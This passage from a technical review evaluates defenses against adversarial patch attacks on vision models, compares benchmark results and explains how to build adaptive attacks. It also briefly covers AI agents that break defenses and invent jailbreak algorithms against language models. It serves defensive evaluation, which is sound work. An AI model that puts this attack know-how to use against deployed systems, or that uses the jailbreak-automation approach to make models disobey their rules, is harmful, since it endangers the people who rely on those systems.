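| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.2 |

The undefended detectors scored 92.70 on clean images. Zheng and colleagues report an undefended average of 30.74 on attacked images, which looks too low and would mean that even DIFFender recovered more than 25 points. In their breakdown by attack, the undefended detectors averaged 51.9 across five attacks. On the same five, SAC averaged 61.0 and NutNet 76.5, almost exactly their overall averages in the table. SAC therefore probably added about nine points and NutNet about 25.

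The fourth-placed defense is a modified version of local gradient smoothing. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that darkening would not remove most current patches, because attackers already optimize them to be smooth. They kept the rule that finds suspicious areas but, instead of darkening those areas, filled them in as the other defenses do. The 71.58 result is therefore little evidence of how well the original defense works.

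The benchmark also compared how accurately each defense marks the patch with how well it protects the detector. Under AdvPatch, the area marked by NAPGuard overlapped the true patches by 65.18%, compared with only 20.80% for NutNet. Yet the detector scored almost the same with either defense, 74.36 with NAPGuard and 72.32 with NutNet. A defense can work without outlining the patch accurately if it removes enough of the patch and the extra area it covers is mostly background.

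### How the benchmark attacked each defense

For SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks that each defense's designers had already published. They designed their own attacks for the other four. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defense's output to the loss, and for smoothing, they added a term that rewards smooth patches. They attacked PAD indirectly.

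The attacks easily got past SAC, and those that used the smoothness term got past smoothing. PAD was largely unaffected, DIFFender was affected less than NutNet, and Z-Mask and Jedi also held up well. Zheng and colleagues concluded that defenses are relatively robust if they use complex or random models or look for a property that all patches share.

SAC's result is surprising because a similar attack had lowered its mAP by only one point in its designers' own test. The results probably differ because the benchmark used smooth universal patches worn by people, which look little like the patches SAC was trained on.

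### PAD and its indirect attack

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs no training on patches. It is based on the observations that a patch's content is unrelated to its surroundings and that its image quality usually differs from the photograph's because the patch was made separately.

1. PAD slides a window over the image and computes the mutual information between each window and its neighbors, which gives one heatmap.
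2. It recompresses the image as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. An area changes least when the new setting is close to the one at which it was last compressed, so a pasted patch can stand out. This gives a second heatmap.
3. It averages the two maps, keeps the hottest 20% of pixels and removes small specks.
4. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network for outlining objects, divides the image into regions. PAD blacks out every region that lies at least half inside the hot area.

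Jing and colleagues tested PAD on Faster R-CNN against six naturalistic patches. The patches lowered the detector's score from 96.13 to between 47.66 and 74.30, and PAD raised it to between 68.40 and 89.21.

Zheng and colleagues decided they could not follow gradients through SAM, so they constrained the patch to match its surroundings in content and quality, hoping PAD would overlook it. They did not optimize the patch against PAD itself.

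SAM is an ordinary neural network with computable gradients, which makes the obstacle smaller. Counting pixel values, applying the 20% cutoff and choosing regions are harder to differentiate, but BPDA was designed for such steps.

An attacker might also find it easier to change how SAM outlines the patch than to make the patch blend in. If a patch covers 2,000 pixels, all of them hot, and SAM outlines it as its own region, PAD removes it. But if SAM outlines the patch only together with 3,000 cool pixels of the surrounding shirt, 40% of the region is hot and PAD keeps it. The indirect attack does not steer the patch toward this outcome.

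The published formula for the first heatmap also does not match the idea behind it. A patch unrelated to its surroundings should have low mutual information with them, but PAD uses the mutual information itself as heat and keeps the hottest areas. If one window has the pixel values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the next has 5, 6, 7 and 8, each value in the first pairs with exactly one value in the second. The formula then gives 2 bits, the maximum for four pixels, even if all the values are random. Two windows that each contain a single pixel value give 0 bits. Unless PAD's code reverses the map, it highlights busy areas, much as Jedi's entropy does, so it could still highlight a patch that matches its surroundings in content.

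PAD's static scores also did not predict how well it would do on photographs of printed patches. Zheng and colleagues took 540 pictures of 30 patches at several distances, angles and light levels. On these pictures, several defenses that had ranked below PAD did better than it. PAD found the patches but often mistook people for patches too.

### NutNet's adaptive test

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced NutNet, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on clean photographs, in a way that deliberately limits its ability to rebuild anything unusual. NutNet splits each image into blocks, rebuilds them one by one, and masks the parts that come out badly. Its network has only about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million for SAC's network.

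Lin and colleagues added NutNet's reconstruction error to the attack loss, weighted by $\alpha$, and tested one value of $\alpha$ above 1 and one below. They left the masking step out of the optimization because it is not differentiable. The table gives AP50.

| Patch | YOLOv2 alone | YOLOv2 with NutNet | YOLOv3 alone | YOLOv3 with NutNet | YOLOv4 alone | YOLOv4 with NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
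| Static | 31.0 | 78.0 | 20.6 | 83.7 | 41.7 | 82.9 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha>1$ | 78.0 | 79.6 | 63.0 | 80.5 | 66.0 | 84.9 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha<1$ | 52.0 | 78.6 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 85.2 |

On YOLOv2 and YOLOv4, both adaptive patches did less damage than the static patch, which the attacker could have reused. The search therefore failed on two of the three detectors, and the test gives little evidence about what a better search would find. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the attack's two goals, whose gradients pointed more than 90 degrees apart throughout. DisPatch's designers reported the same conflict, but neither group tried an orthogonal attack. Zheng and colleagues repeated Lin and colleagues' attack, so their result has the same weaknesses.

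Lin and colleagues used a similar attack on SAC with YOLOv3 and reported a score of 43.7, compared with 45.6 against the static patch. They took the lower score as a sign that adaptive attacks defeat SAC, but most of the damage came from SAC missing an ordinary patch.

### Whether random and complex defenses are more robust

The benchmark's conclusion about complex and random defenses is based partly on how far each defense's score fell. Jedi, Z-Mask and DIFFender had the three lowest averages in the static test, so they had little benefit to lose. A defense that drops slightly from a low score can still end up worse than one that falls further from a high score.

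DIFFender's randomness is also weak support for the claim. The benchmark reused an attack from DIFFender's designers that had seemed weak when they ran it on other defenses, and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because its public code was incomplete. We can't tell whether DIFFender is robust or just hard to attack until someone attacks it with accurate gradients and enough averaging.

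The claim about shared properties is better supported, since a patch that suppresses a property it needs must lose strength. But Zheng and colleagues tested it with the attacks that Jedi's and Z-Mask's designers devised, so their results are not independent evidence that patches need high entropy or extreme activations.

### Defenses in front of an adversarially trained detector

Zhang and colleagues compared their wavelet defense, ASD, with earlier defenses by putting each in front of the same Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They repeated the comparison with a standard Faster R-CNN. The table shows AP50 under AdvPatch and under AdvTshirt, an attack that prints a larger patch on a T-shirt and models how the fabric bends. The APE defense clips unusually large values inside the network.

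| Added defense | Standard, AdvPatch | Standard, AdvTshirt | Adversarially trained, AdvPatch | Adversarially trained, AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 8.93 | 55.46 | 9.59 |
| SAC | 57.72 | 35.53 | 55.46 | 9.01 |
| APE | 47.96 | 25.38 | 58.28 | 41.96 |
| Smoothing | 24.76 | 3.51 | 63.27 | 35.41 |
| Jedi | 64.40 | 27.36 | 72.04 | 30.17 |
| NAPGuard | 47.00 | 10.86 | 82.13 | 36.84 |
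| ASD | 58.78 | 60.16 | 88.00 | 62.04 |

All these scores come from adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues computed gradients directly through smoothing and APE. For SAC and Jedi, they treated each defense as the identity function on the backward pass. For NAPGuard, they added a loss term aimed at its patch detector.

With the trained detector, SAC scored 55.46 under AdvPatch, the same as no defense to two decimal places. Its network probably marked almost nothing. If so, SAC returns the image unchanged, the identity is an exact substitute for it, and the adaptive attack is the same as an ordinary attack that ignores SAC.

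SAC added 21 points on the standard detector, so it must have recognized some of the patches made for that model. A trained detector forces the attacker to use different patterns, which SAC apparently had not learned to recognize. With SAC added, the standard detector even scored higher than the trained one, by two points under AdvPatch and 27 under AdvTshirt.

Smoothing, by contrast, did worse than no defense on the standard detector, but on the trained one it added 8 points under AdvPatch and 26 under AdvTshirt. As with ASD, which also works better with a trained detector, the likely reason is that the attacker needs more contrast to fool the trained detector, and smoothing darkens high-contrast areas. NAPGuard gained even more from being paired with the trained detector, perhaps because stronger patterns are also easier for its patch detector to find.

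The comparison favors the older defenses in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues reported the worst result of three adaptive attacks on ASD but attacked each of the others in only one way. The identity gives an attacker no information about how to avoid a mask, so a better attack on Jedi could well lower its 72.04. The comparison also favors ASD, because Zhang and colleagues tuned its threshold and number of levels against AdvPatch on this same trained detector, while the older defenses mostly kept their original settings.

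### Adversarial training with patches

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the detector itself on patches instead of putting a defense in front of it. For each object in a training image, they added a patch at a random place inside its box with 50% probability. They divided the patch into 64 squares, kept the half where the loss had the largest gradients, and let those pixels change by up to 64/255. They also added noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image. One gradient computation updated the patch, the noise and the detector's weights. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for ordinary adversarial training.

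They then compared the trained Faster R-CNN with defenses placed in front of a standard one, all under adaptive attack. AdvTexture covers a person's clothing with a repeating pattern and AdvCaT covers it with camouflage, so both attacks use a larger area than a small patch. The table gives AP50.

| Defense | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Smoothing | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
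| PatchZero | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Ad-YOLO | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The PatchZero paper claimed that a defender who keeps training against adaptive patches eventually wins. In this comparison, PatchZero added about one point. Li and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description, so the small gain may partly reflect their version.

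They write that ordinary adversarial training beat every defense that does not use adversarial training. This is true for the clothing attacks, but SAC and Jedi both scored higher under AdvPatch. They also call SAC the best of these defenses under AdvPatch, although Jedi scored seven points higher.

The faint noise improved the detector's score more than the patches did. A detector trained on square patches alone scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the 37.3 it scored without this training. Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. Li and colleagues suggest that training only on small patches makes the detector overfit to them.

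PBCAT's benefit also depends on the detector. On FCOS, a single-pass detector, PBCAT raised the score under AdvPatch only from 53.9 to 58.0, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 29.9. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT raised the score from 2.4 to 56.3.

The detector has no mask or threshold in front of it, so an attacker can compute its gradients directly. Li and colleagues also attacked their trained Faster R-CNN with patches made for their trained FCOS and DN-DETR. Faster R-CNN scored 80.7 and 83.1 against those patches, higher than its 77.6 against patches made for it, so this test gives no sign of gradient masking.

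### Why the comparisons disagree

Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues got closely matching results wherever they tested the same thing. The two teams work in the same laboratory at Tsinghua University and share several authors, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. Both comparisons differ more from the benchmark than from each other.

Jedi came seventh of nine in the benchmark's static test but led the older defenses on the Tsinghua team's standard detector. The benchmark averaged over 11 detectors and many attacks, while the Tsinghua result comes from one detector and one patch attack. Jedi also depends on thresholds set from the entropy of clean images. Jing and colleagues found that its default settings worked poorly in their setup and had to retune them for some patches.

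NAPGuard's designers never tested it against an adaptive attack. It came third in the static test, but its score fell to 47.00 under an adaptive attack when it was paired with a standard detector. With the trained detector it scored 82.13, which shows how much the detector can add.

SAC's scores vary the most, and much of the variation appears even without an adaptive attack. Jing and colleagues measured how often SAC covered at least half of a patch on Faster R-CNN. It did so for every patch made by DPatch, whose noisy squares closely resemble SAC's training patches. The rate fell to 34–38% for printable patches worn by people and to 0–1.33% for five of six naturalistic patches. A single score for SAC therefore depends mostly on which patches the tester chose.

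### Naturalistic patches

The patches SAC misses most often come from attacks that make patches look like ordinary pictures. GNAP starts from an image generator, which turns a list of numbers into a picture, and searches for numbers whose picture fools the detector. DM-NAP does the same with a diffusion model. Neither attack optimizes against a defense. Zheng and colleagues used dog pictures for both and reported these AP50 scores:

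| Attack | None | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | DIFFender | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 57.34 | 74.36 | 51.59 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 75.48 | 81.26 | 67.51 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 72.16 | 74.01 | 72.08 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

SAC made no difference against GNAP, and the area it marked overlapped the patches by 0.07%. But GNAP also did little harm. It lowered the undefended detectors' scores by about 19 points from their clean average, while AdvPatch lowered them by about 59. Against every defense in the table except NAPGuard, an attacker would have done better with AdvPatch, even though the defense caught part of it. Against NAPGuard, AdvPatch and DM-NAP did equally well.

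Other patches from GNAP's method are much stronger. The six that Jing and colleagues tested on YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, lowered its score from 95.72 to between 29.67 and 38.35. With SAC in place, the score was still about 40 or below for five of the six, so a naturalistic patch can be both unnoticed and harmful.

The usual explanation is that the fine detail of a naturalistic patch resembles its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic patches and others. They also compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how differently a standard network represents two sets of images. Among patches made to attack Faster R-CNN, the FID between any two of AdvPatch, T-SEA and TC-EGA (which makes clothing textures) was 57 to 75. The FID between these three and the naturalistic patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, was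 149 to 173.

By the same measure, GNAP's patches were further from clean photographs than AdvPatch's, at 159 against 91. They get past the defenses because they are unlike the patches the defenses learned to find, not because they look more like ordinary pictures. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, its score under GNAP rose from 70.03 to 76.86, which supports this explanation.

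### Invisible patches

A patch can also escape notice by resembling the part of the image it covers. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) presents a two-stage attack on image classifiers that makes such patches.

The attack first chooses a location, favoring areas that Grad-CAM marks as important to the classifier and areas of varied texture, where people are less likely to notice changes. Starting from the original pixels, it then raises the probability of the wrong label, with a penalty on changes that a person would notice. Each update scales a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, so a pixel of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) might become (0.88, 0.44, 0.22), which is brighter but has the same hue.

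In a study, 28 people picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a simpler attack, MPGD. MPGD is ordinary PGD confined to a patch, with each pixel changed by at most 16/255.

Dutta and Zhang made the patches on an undefended ResNet-50 with the target label "toaster", then ran the images through six defenses. The table gives the share of images that the classifier still labelled "toaster".

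| Defense | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN | MPGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 0.3% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Watermarking | 1.4% | 54.0% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 53.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 39.8% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

Although IAP was a static attack, it defeated every defense more thoroughly than the conspicuous patches did. Even MPGD succeeded more than 92% of the time against DIFFender and DiffPAD. Both defenses look for areas that a diffusion model fails to restore, so they have little to detect when a patch stays close to the original image. On an undefended ResNet-50, IAP made the model predict the attacker's chosen label on 99.5% of images, so making the patch hard to see barely reduced its success rate there.

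The patches were large (84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the image), and IAP works less well with smaller ones. The attacker also has to make a new patch for each image, which is easy with a digital file but much harder when the image comes from a camera. Dutta and Zhang printed some of their patches, which succeeded 70% of the time on average, but did not test the printed ones against any of the six defenses.

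## How to test a patch defense so that the result holds

Smoothing, SAC and Ad-YOLO all did well in adaptive tests that their own designers ran, but each gave almost no protection in at least one later test by another team. An evaluator therefore has to check how well the attacker searched for an effective patch.

### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

In 2017 hardly any published defense against adversarial examples came with an adaptive test. The share rose to about a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues asked whether better testing had produced better defenses. They chose thirteen defenses that covered many different ideas and reported on every one. Their attacks broke all thirteen, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. When they wrote to the designers, every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked, and only one team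 did not reply.

The attacks needed no new technique, and each was simpler than the adaptive attack in the defense's original paper, which suggests that the designers had the tools but used them badly. The table restates the paper's six recurring themes as errors and counts how many of the thirteen cases illustrate each one. A defense can appear in several rows.

| Typical error | What to do instead | Cases |
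|---|---|---|
| Leaving part of the defense out of the attack, or adding loss terms it does not need | Attack the full defense, or something very close to it | 7 |
| Fighting every component of a complicated defense at once | Find the one or two components whose failure is enough | 6 |
| Keeping the usual goal when another is easier to reach | Try a particular wrong label, or imitate the internal features of an image from another class | 6 |
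| Optimizing a loss whose best value is not a successful attack | Use a loss in which a higher value always means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Relying on one search method and one setting | Use more steps and restarts, and try searches that need no gradient | 5 |
| Adversarially training the model with a weak attack | Train with an attack strong enough to find the model's failures | 3 |

The fourth error is easy to miss because a better optimizer does not fix it. The two-pixel attacker who heavily penalized all contrast made this error. That attacker could have solved the optimization problem perfectly and still wrongly concluded that the defense works.

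The part of a patch defense to attack is usually the step that locates the patch. If that step fails, the masking and filling that follow can't remove the patch.

### Attack the whole pipeline

The function that the attacker optimizes should contain every step from the incoming image to the final answer, including any rule that combines several answers. This is because a patch succeeds only if it still makes the final answer wrong after the defense has acted on it. Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing formula in their attack and cut the accuracy of a model defended by smoothing from 78% to 14%. Lin and colleagues left NutNet's mask out of their attack, and on two of three detectors their adaptive patches did less damage than the static one. PAD's robustness remains in dispute because the 2025 benchmark attacked it only indirectly.

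When a step in the defense blocks the gradient, the evaluator has to supply a substitute, and can test it by moving the patch slightly along the estimated gradient, running the real defense, and checking whether the loss went up. In the two-pixel model of smoothing, the identity substitute implies that raising $b$ from 0.60 will raise the defended score, but raising it to 0.61 lowers the score from 0.14 to 0.10. If Naseer and colleagues had run this check on their 2018 patches, they would probably have found the same mismatch.

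### Count an image as lost if any attack succeeds

Take ten images that the defended model gets right when there is no patch, and run three attacks on them.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 7 | 50% |
| C | 8 | 90% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The correct figure is 20%, because the attacker may use a different attack on each image. Reporting only the strongest attack would give 50%, and averaging the three would give 67%. Attack C looks worthless by itself, but leaving it out would raise the 20% to 30%. Weak attacks are therefore worth running if they succeed on images where the strong ones fail.

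The way robust accuracy is counted has to match what the attacker is allowed to do. An attacker who must print a single sticker before seeing any scenes cannot use A on one image and B on another. If A, B and C are three universal patches, this attacker does best with B, and robust accuracy is at most 50%. The 20% figure applies to an attacker who can look at the scene and pick one of the three stickers.

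Object detectors need a variation because average precision is computed over the whole set of images, not for each image. For each image, the evaluator can keep the patch that raised the detector's loss most, then compute average precision once over all the patched images. This only approximates the worst case, because the patch that raises the loss most does not always lower average precision most.

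*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) follows the same rule for AI agents that look at web-shop pages an attacker has altered. For each page, the evaluators took the worst result from three attacks: an adaptive attack on the pixels, an adaptive attack that favored smooth changes, and the earlier attack made without knowledge of the defense. On 60 pages, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added random noise. The attack on the noise defense averaged only two random draws per step, so the 12.1% could well be too high.

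### Check that the attack itself works

An evaluator should first compare the adaptive attack with the static one. If the adaptive attack does less damage, as in the tests of NutNet and Ad-YOLO, the search has failed. Starting the search from the static patch and saving the best result along the way keeps the adaptive attack from doing less damage than the static one, but the evaluator should still report the two attacks separately. If the static patch accounts for nearly all the damage, the adaptive search probably needs repair.

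The search also has to run until it stops improving. The evaluator can double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls further, then do the same with the number of random restarts and, if the defense is randomized, the number of random draws. Neither the adaptive test of DiffPAD nor that of DisPatch showed that the search had stopped improving.

The next step is to enlarge the patch until accuracy collapses. An attacker who controls the entire image can replace it with a photograph of something else, so no defense can keep its accuracy at that size. If a defended classifier scores 60% with a patch covering 5% of the image, 58% at 20% and 57% at 80%, the attacker's gradients are probably useless at every size, because no plausible defense behaves like that. A collapse at 80% gives some assurance that the attack can succeed when success is possible, though it does not break a defense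 that only claims to stop small patches.

Some defenses are built for a limited range of patch sizes. SAC's shape completion on COCO covers squares of up to 125 pixels, so a larger patch might succeed only because it falls outside that range. An evaluator who enlarges the patch should also extend SAC's list of sizes to match. Otherwise, the patch may succeed without the test showing whether the attack on the mask works.

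### Attack again after every change to the defense

The patch that works best against an old defense is rarely the one that works best against a new one. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. They attacked infrared-adapted versions of vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them. They used a single patch, a grid of curved lines, for all images. On pictures of people, it made CLIP, a model that matches images to labels, choose a label other than "person" 94.33% of the time.

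Hu and colleagues then adversarially trained the model on pictures carrying randomly shifted and distorted versions of the patch. The original patch now succeeded only 15.33% of the time, a drop of 79 points. But when they ran their search again on the trained model, the new patch succeeded 78.00% of the time, a drop of only about 16 points. Testing only the original patch would have overstated how much protection the training gave.

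The attacker in this experiment had no access to gradients or the model's weights. It kept a population of 50 candidate patches and improved them over 100 rounds by combining and altering them. It scored the candidates using the model's internal representation of each image.

Hu and colleagues also tried two repair methods modelled on Hayes's watermarking defense, which cut the attack's success to 45.33%, or to 24.67% when the defense was given the patch's location. They did not optimize a new patch against either. Adversarial training had the best static result of the three, but nobody knows how it would rank if a new patch were optimized against each defense.

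The rule also applies to small changes, such as raising a threshold or adding a filter, and to changing the model behind the defense. For example, the worst attack on the wavelet defense ASD was different for each of its two detectors.

### Report the clean and undefended scores too

*PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single comparison can be. It attacks world action models, which control robots by combining a learned model of how scenes look and change with a component that chooses movements. It also proposes a defense, PASA-KV Guard, which weakens the contribution of any part of the image that the movement-choosing component relies on unusually heavily. The table gives the share of tasks a simulated robot completed.

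| Defense | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.50% | 1.33% |
| Guard on all 30 layers | 53.00% | 49.67% |
| Guard on five chosen layers | 93.50% | 87.50% |

With the Guard on all 30 layers, the robot fails almost half its tasks when nobody is attacking it. The patch lowers its success rate by only about three more points, which would look like near-perfect robustness to a reader who saw that row alone. The undefended row is needed too, because it shows whether the patches were harmful. DisPatch's undefended results show that its most heavily penalized patches barely affected the detector.

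The clean score should also cover everything the model has to do. Hu and colleagues trained their model only on images labelled as people, then measured the attack only on images of people. The attack would have had a 0% success rate against a model that answered "person" to every picture. Their model had not gone that far, since the new patch still made it produce other labels. But their defense results include no clean score showing how well the trained model recognizes a dog or a car.

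### Measure the answer, not the patch-finding

Designers of defenses that locate patches often report how many patches the defense finds. This number is useful for finding faults, but a higher number doesn't always mean better protection. In the 2025 benchmark, NutNet marked patches far less accurately than NAPGuard but protected the detector almost as well.

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) defends vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A simple classifier uses the model's internal state to detect whether a patch is in view. If it detects one, the defense reduces one internal feature whose activity tends to rise when a patch appears. In the main test, the patch came into view for either three or ten short stretches during a task.

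The classifier caught 82% and 85% of the patched frames, with false alarms below 1%. But task success on the main model rose only from 46.8% to 49.2% with three stretches and from 26.0% to 32.4% with ten, compared with 54.4% without any attack.

Perfect detection would not have fixed the defense, because the weak part was its response to the patch. Horiba and colleagues tried a version that always detected correctly whether the patch was present, and with ten stretches it did slightly worse (29.2%) than the version with the imperfect classifier. When the patch stayed in view throughout the task, the undefended model succeeded 12.4% of the time, the defended one 9.0%, and the one with perfect detection 7.4%.

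Detection rates also depend on which patches the tester uses. The classifier trained on the optimized patch flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 5.74% of frames with a plain white patch and 2.17% with a black one. The plain patches may be harmless, but an attacker can learn from them which direction to search in.

### What recent papers test

Static tests are still common in 2026. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for small computers in cars and cameras. The defense cuts the image into blocks, measures how much information each block shares with its neighbors, and simplifies the content of the most unusual blocks. The paper assumes an attacker who knows both the model and the defense, but its experiments use three existing attacks: Brown and colleagues' patch, LaVAN, and a patch that hides people from YOLO detectors.

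The table shows the four papers' results. The first three rows give attack success, so lower is better for the defender, while in the other rows higher is better.

| Defense | Measure | No defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, infrared model | Attack success | 94.33% | 15.33% | 78.00% |
| Watermark-style repair | Attack success | 94.33% | 45.33% | None |
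| Watermark-style repair, location known | Attack success | 94.33% | 24.67% | None |
| PatchBlock, ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 3.0% | 68.65% | None |
| PASA-KV Guard, five layers | Task success | 1.33% | 87.50% | None |
| Detect and Suppress, ten stretches | Task success | 26.0% | 32.4% | None |

Wu, Huang and colleagues state that their patches were fixed and non-adaptive. This is good practice because readers can then see that the 87.50% score was measured against patches made for the undefended robot.

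None of the missing attacks looks hard to set up. The Guard's formula is differentiable, so an attacker could compute gradients through it. Against Detect and Suppress, the obvious step is to add a loss term that lowers the classifier's score, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal values. PatchBlock keeps 85% to 90% of the information in the blocks it simplifies, so its output should stay fairly close to its input. An attacker could therefore reasonably replace it with the identity function when computing gradients, and add a loss term that keeps each block's shared information within the usual range. Whether these attacks would succeed is an open question, but anyone with the code could probably find out in days.

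The robot papers also give reasons to check the attack's loss. Horiba and colleagues used a patch optimized to push the robot's movements away from the correct ones, but an unoptimized picture of a robot gripper did more harm. When shown for ten stretches, the picture cut the undefended model's success rate to 4.4%, compared with 26.0% for the optimized patch. Wu, Huang and colleagues compared six earlier attacks by how much they changed the robot's planned movements and by how many tasks then failed. In three of the 15 pairs, the attack that changed the movements more caused fewer failures. A loss based on movements alone can therefore produce a patch that changes them a lot but causes few failures.

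### Whether software can write the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their attacks on thirteen defenses that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and each attack needed careful fitting to its defense. If they are right, every defense needs its own skilled human attacker, and most will never get one.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested this claim within a year in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They treated an adaptive attack as a combination of reusable building blocks and had a program search through the combinations. The program did clearly better than AutoAttack, the standard fixed package, on ten of 24 defenses, finding between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the rest it was slightly stronger or about equal. The program automates fitting an attack to a defense,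 but it can only use building blocks that somebody has already included.

AI agents can go further, since they can read a defense's code and write new attack code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 51 implementations of published defenses, plus 24 that Carlini and Kurakin had earlier rewritten as tidy exercises for a self-study course. All of them guard against slight changes to the whole image. An agent succeeds if it lowers a defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that version, got through at each of four steps.

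| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get an answer | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Take one step along the gradient that produces adversarial examples | 13 |
| Extend this to a full iterative attack that breaks the defense | 11 |

Many of the failures were unrelated to security. Twenty defenses never ran properly, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. The later failures were of familiar kinds. In one case, the agent replaced a blocked step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the pixels, which was nonzero but gave the attack no useful direction. The agent never found the fix when a gradient misled it in this way.

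The results improved within months. In the version of the paper published at ICML, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 30% of the real defenses. These figures are for 2025 models, and current models would probably do much better.

By 2026 agents were also inventing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly propose, test and refine algorithms for making language models disobey their rules. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that this kind of automated research should become the minimum test for any defense. Adapting the method to patches would take some work, but nothing in it depends on text.

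The 2020 claim still holds for a fixed attack run unchanged on every defense, but not for software that studies the defense first. It makes sense for an evaluator to include an agent as one more attacker when counting lost images, since this can only lower the defense's score. An agent's failure to break a defense proves little. The benchmark included defenses that researchers had already broken in print, and giving the 2025 agents the paper describing the break did not significantly raise their success rate.

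### How much the attacker should be assumed to know

Some designers object that this kind of attacker does not exist. Someone who sticks a poster on a wall does not have the detector's weights or the defense's thresholds. The printer changes the colors, the camera's distance and angle vary, and nobody can print a new patch for every video frame. Most such attackers would download a published patch, and defenses such as SAC and JPEG compression recover much of the performance lost to those patches. By this argument, judging defenses by white-box scores means rejecting some that would help in practice.

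The objection conflates secrecy with physical limits. Physical limits are real, and the evaluator can build them into the test by restricting the patch to printable colors, requiring one patch to work across many views, and averaging over angles and lighting. But these limits constrain static and adaptive attackers equally, so adding them to the threat model still leaves open what happens when the attacker accounts for the defense.

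Printing weakens patches, but they can still work. Hu and colleagues put cold patches under a person's outer clothing and filmed the wearer with an infrared camera at distances of 6 to 13 meters. The patches succeeded on average in 70.76% of frames indoors and 73.96% outdoors, but no defense was in place. DorPatch's printed pieces worked against the PatchCleanser defense.

Secrecy protects a defense less than it seems to, because designers publish their methods and anyone who buys a camera containing the defense can test patches on it for months. An attacker also does not need complete knowledge. The attacker who restored the infrared attack to 78.00% had no access to the model's gradients or weights. That attacker did see the model's internal description of each image, which a user of an ordinary online service would not, so the result does not extend to every outsider. Once one skilled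 attacker posts a working patch online, thousands of unskilled ones can print it.

A designer can reasonably claim less than white-box robustness, but should then state what the attacker can see, how many tries are allowed and what the patch may look like, and run adaptive tests within those limits. Claiming only that a defense stops patches made for the undefended model is honest, and such a defense can be useful, for instance on a shop camera that nobody has much reason to attack, but reporting the same score as robustness is misleading.

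### Fixed photographs of printed patches

APRICOT is a public collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Its makers optimized the patches against ordinary object detectors and then photographed them from different distances and angles. Liu and colleagues used it to test SAC on printed patches.

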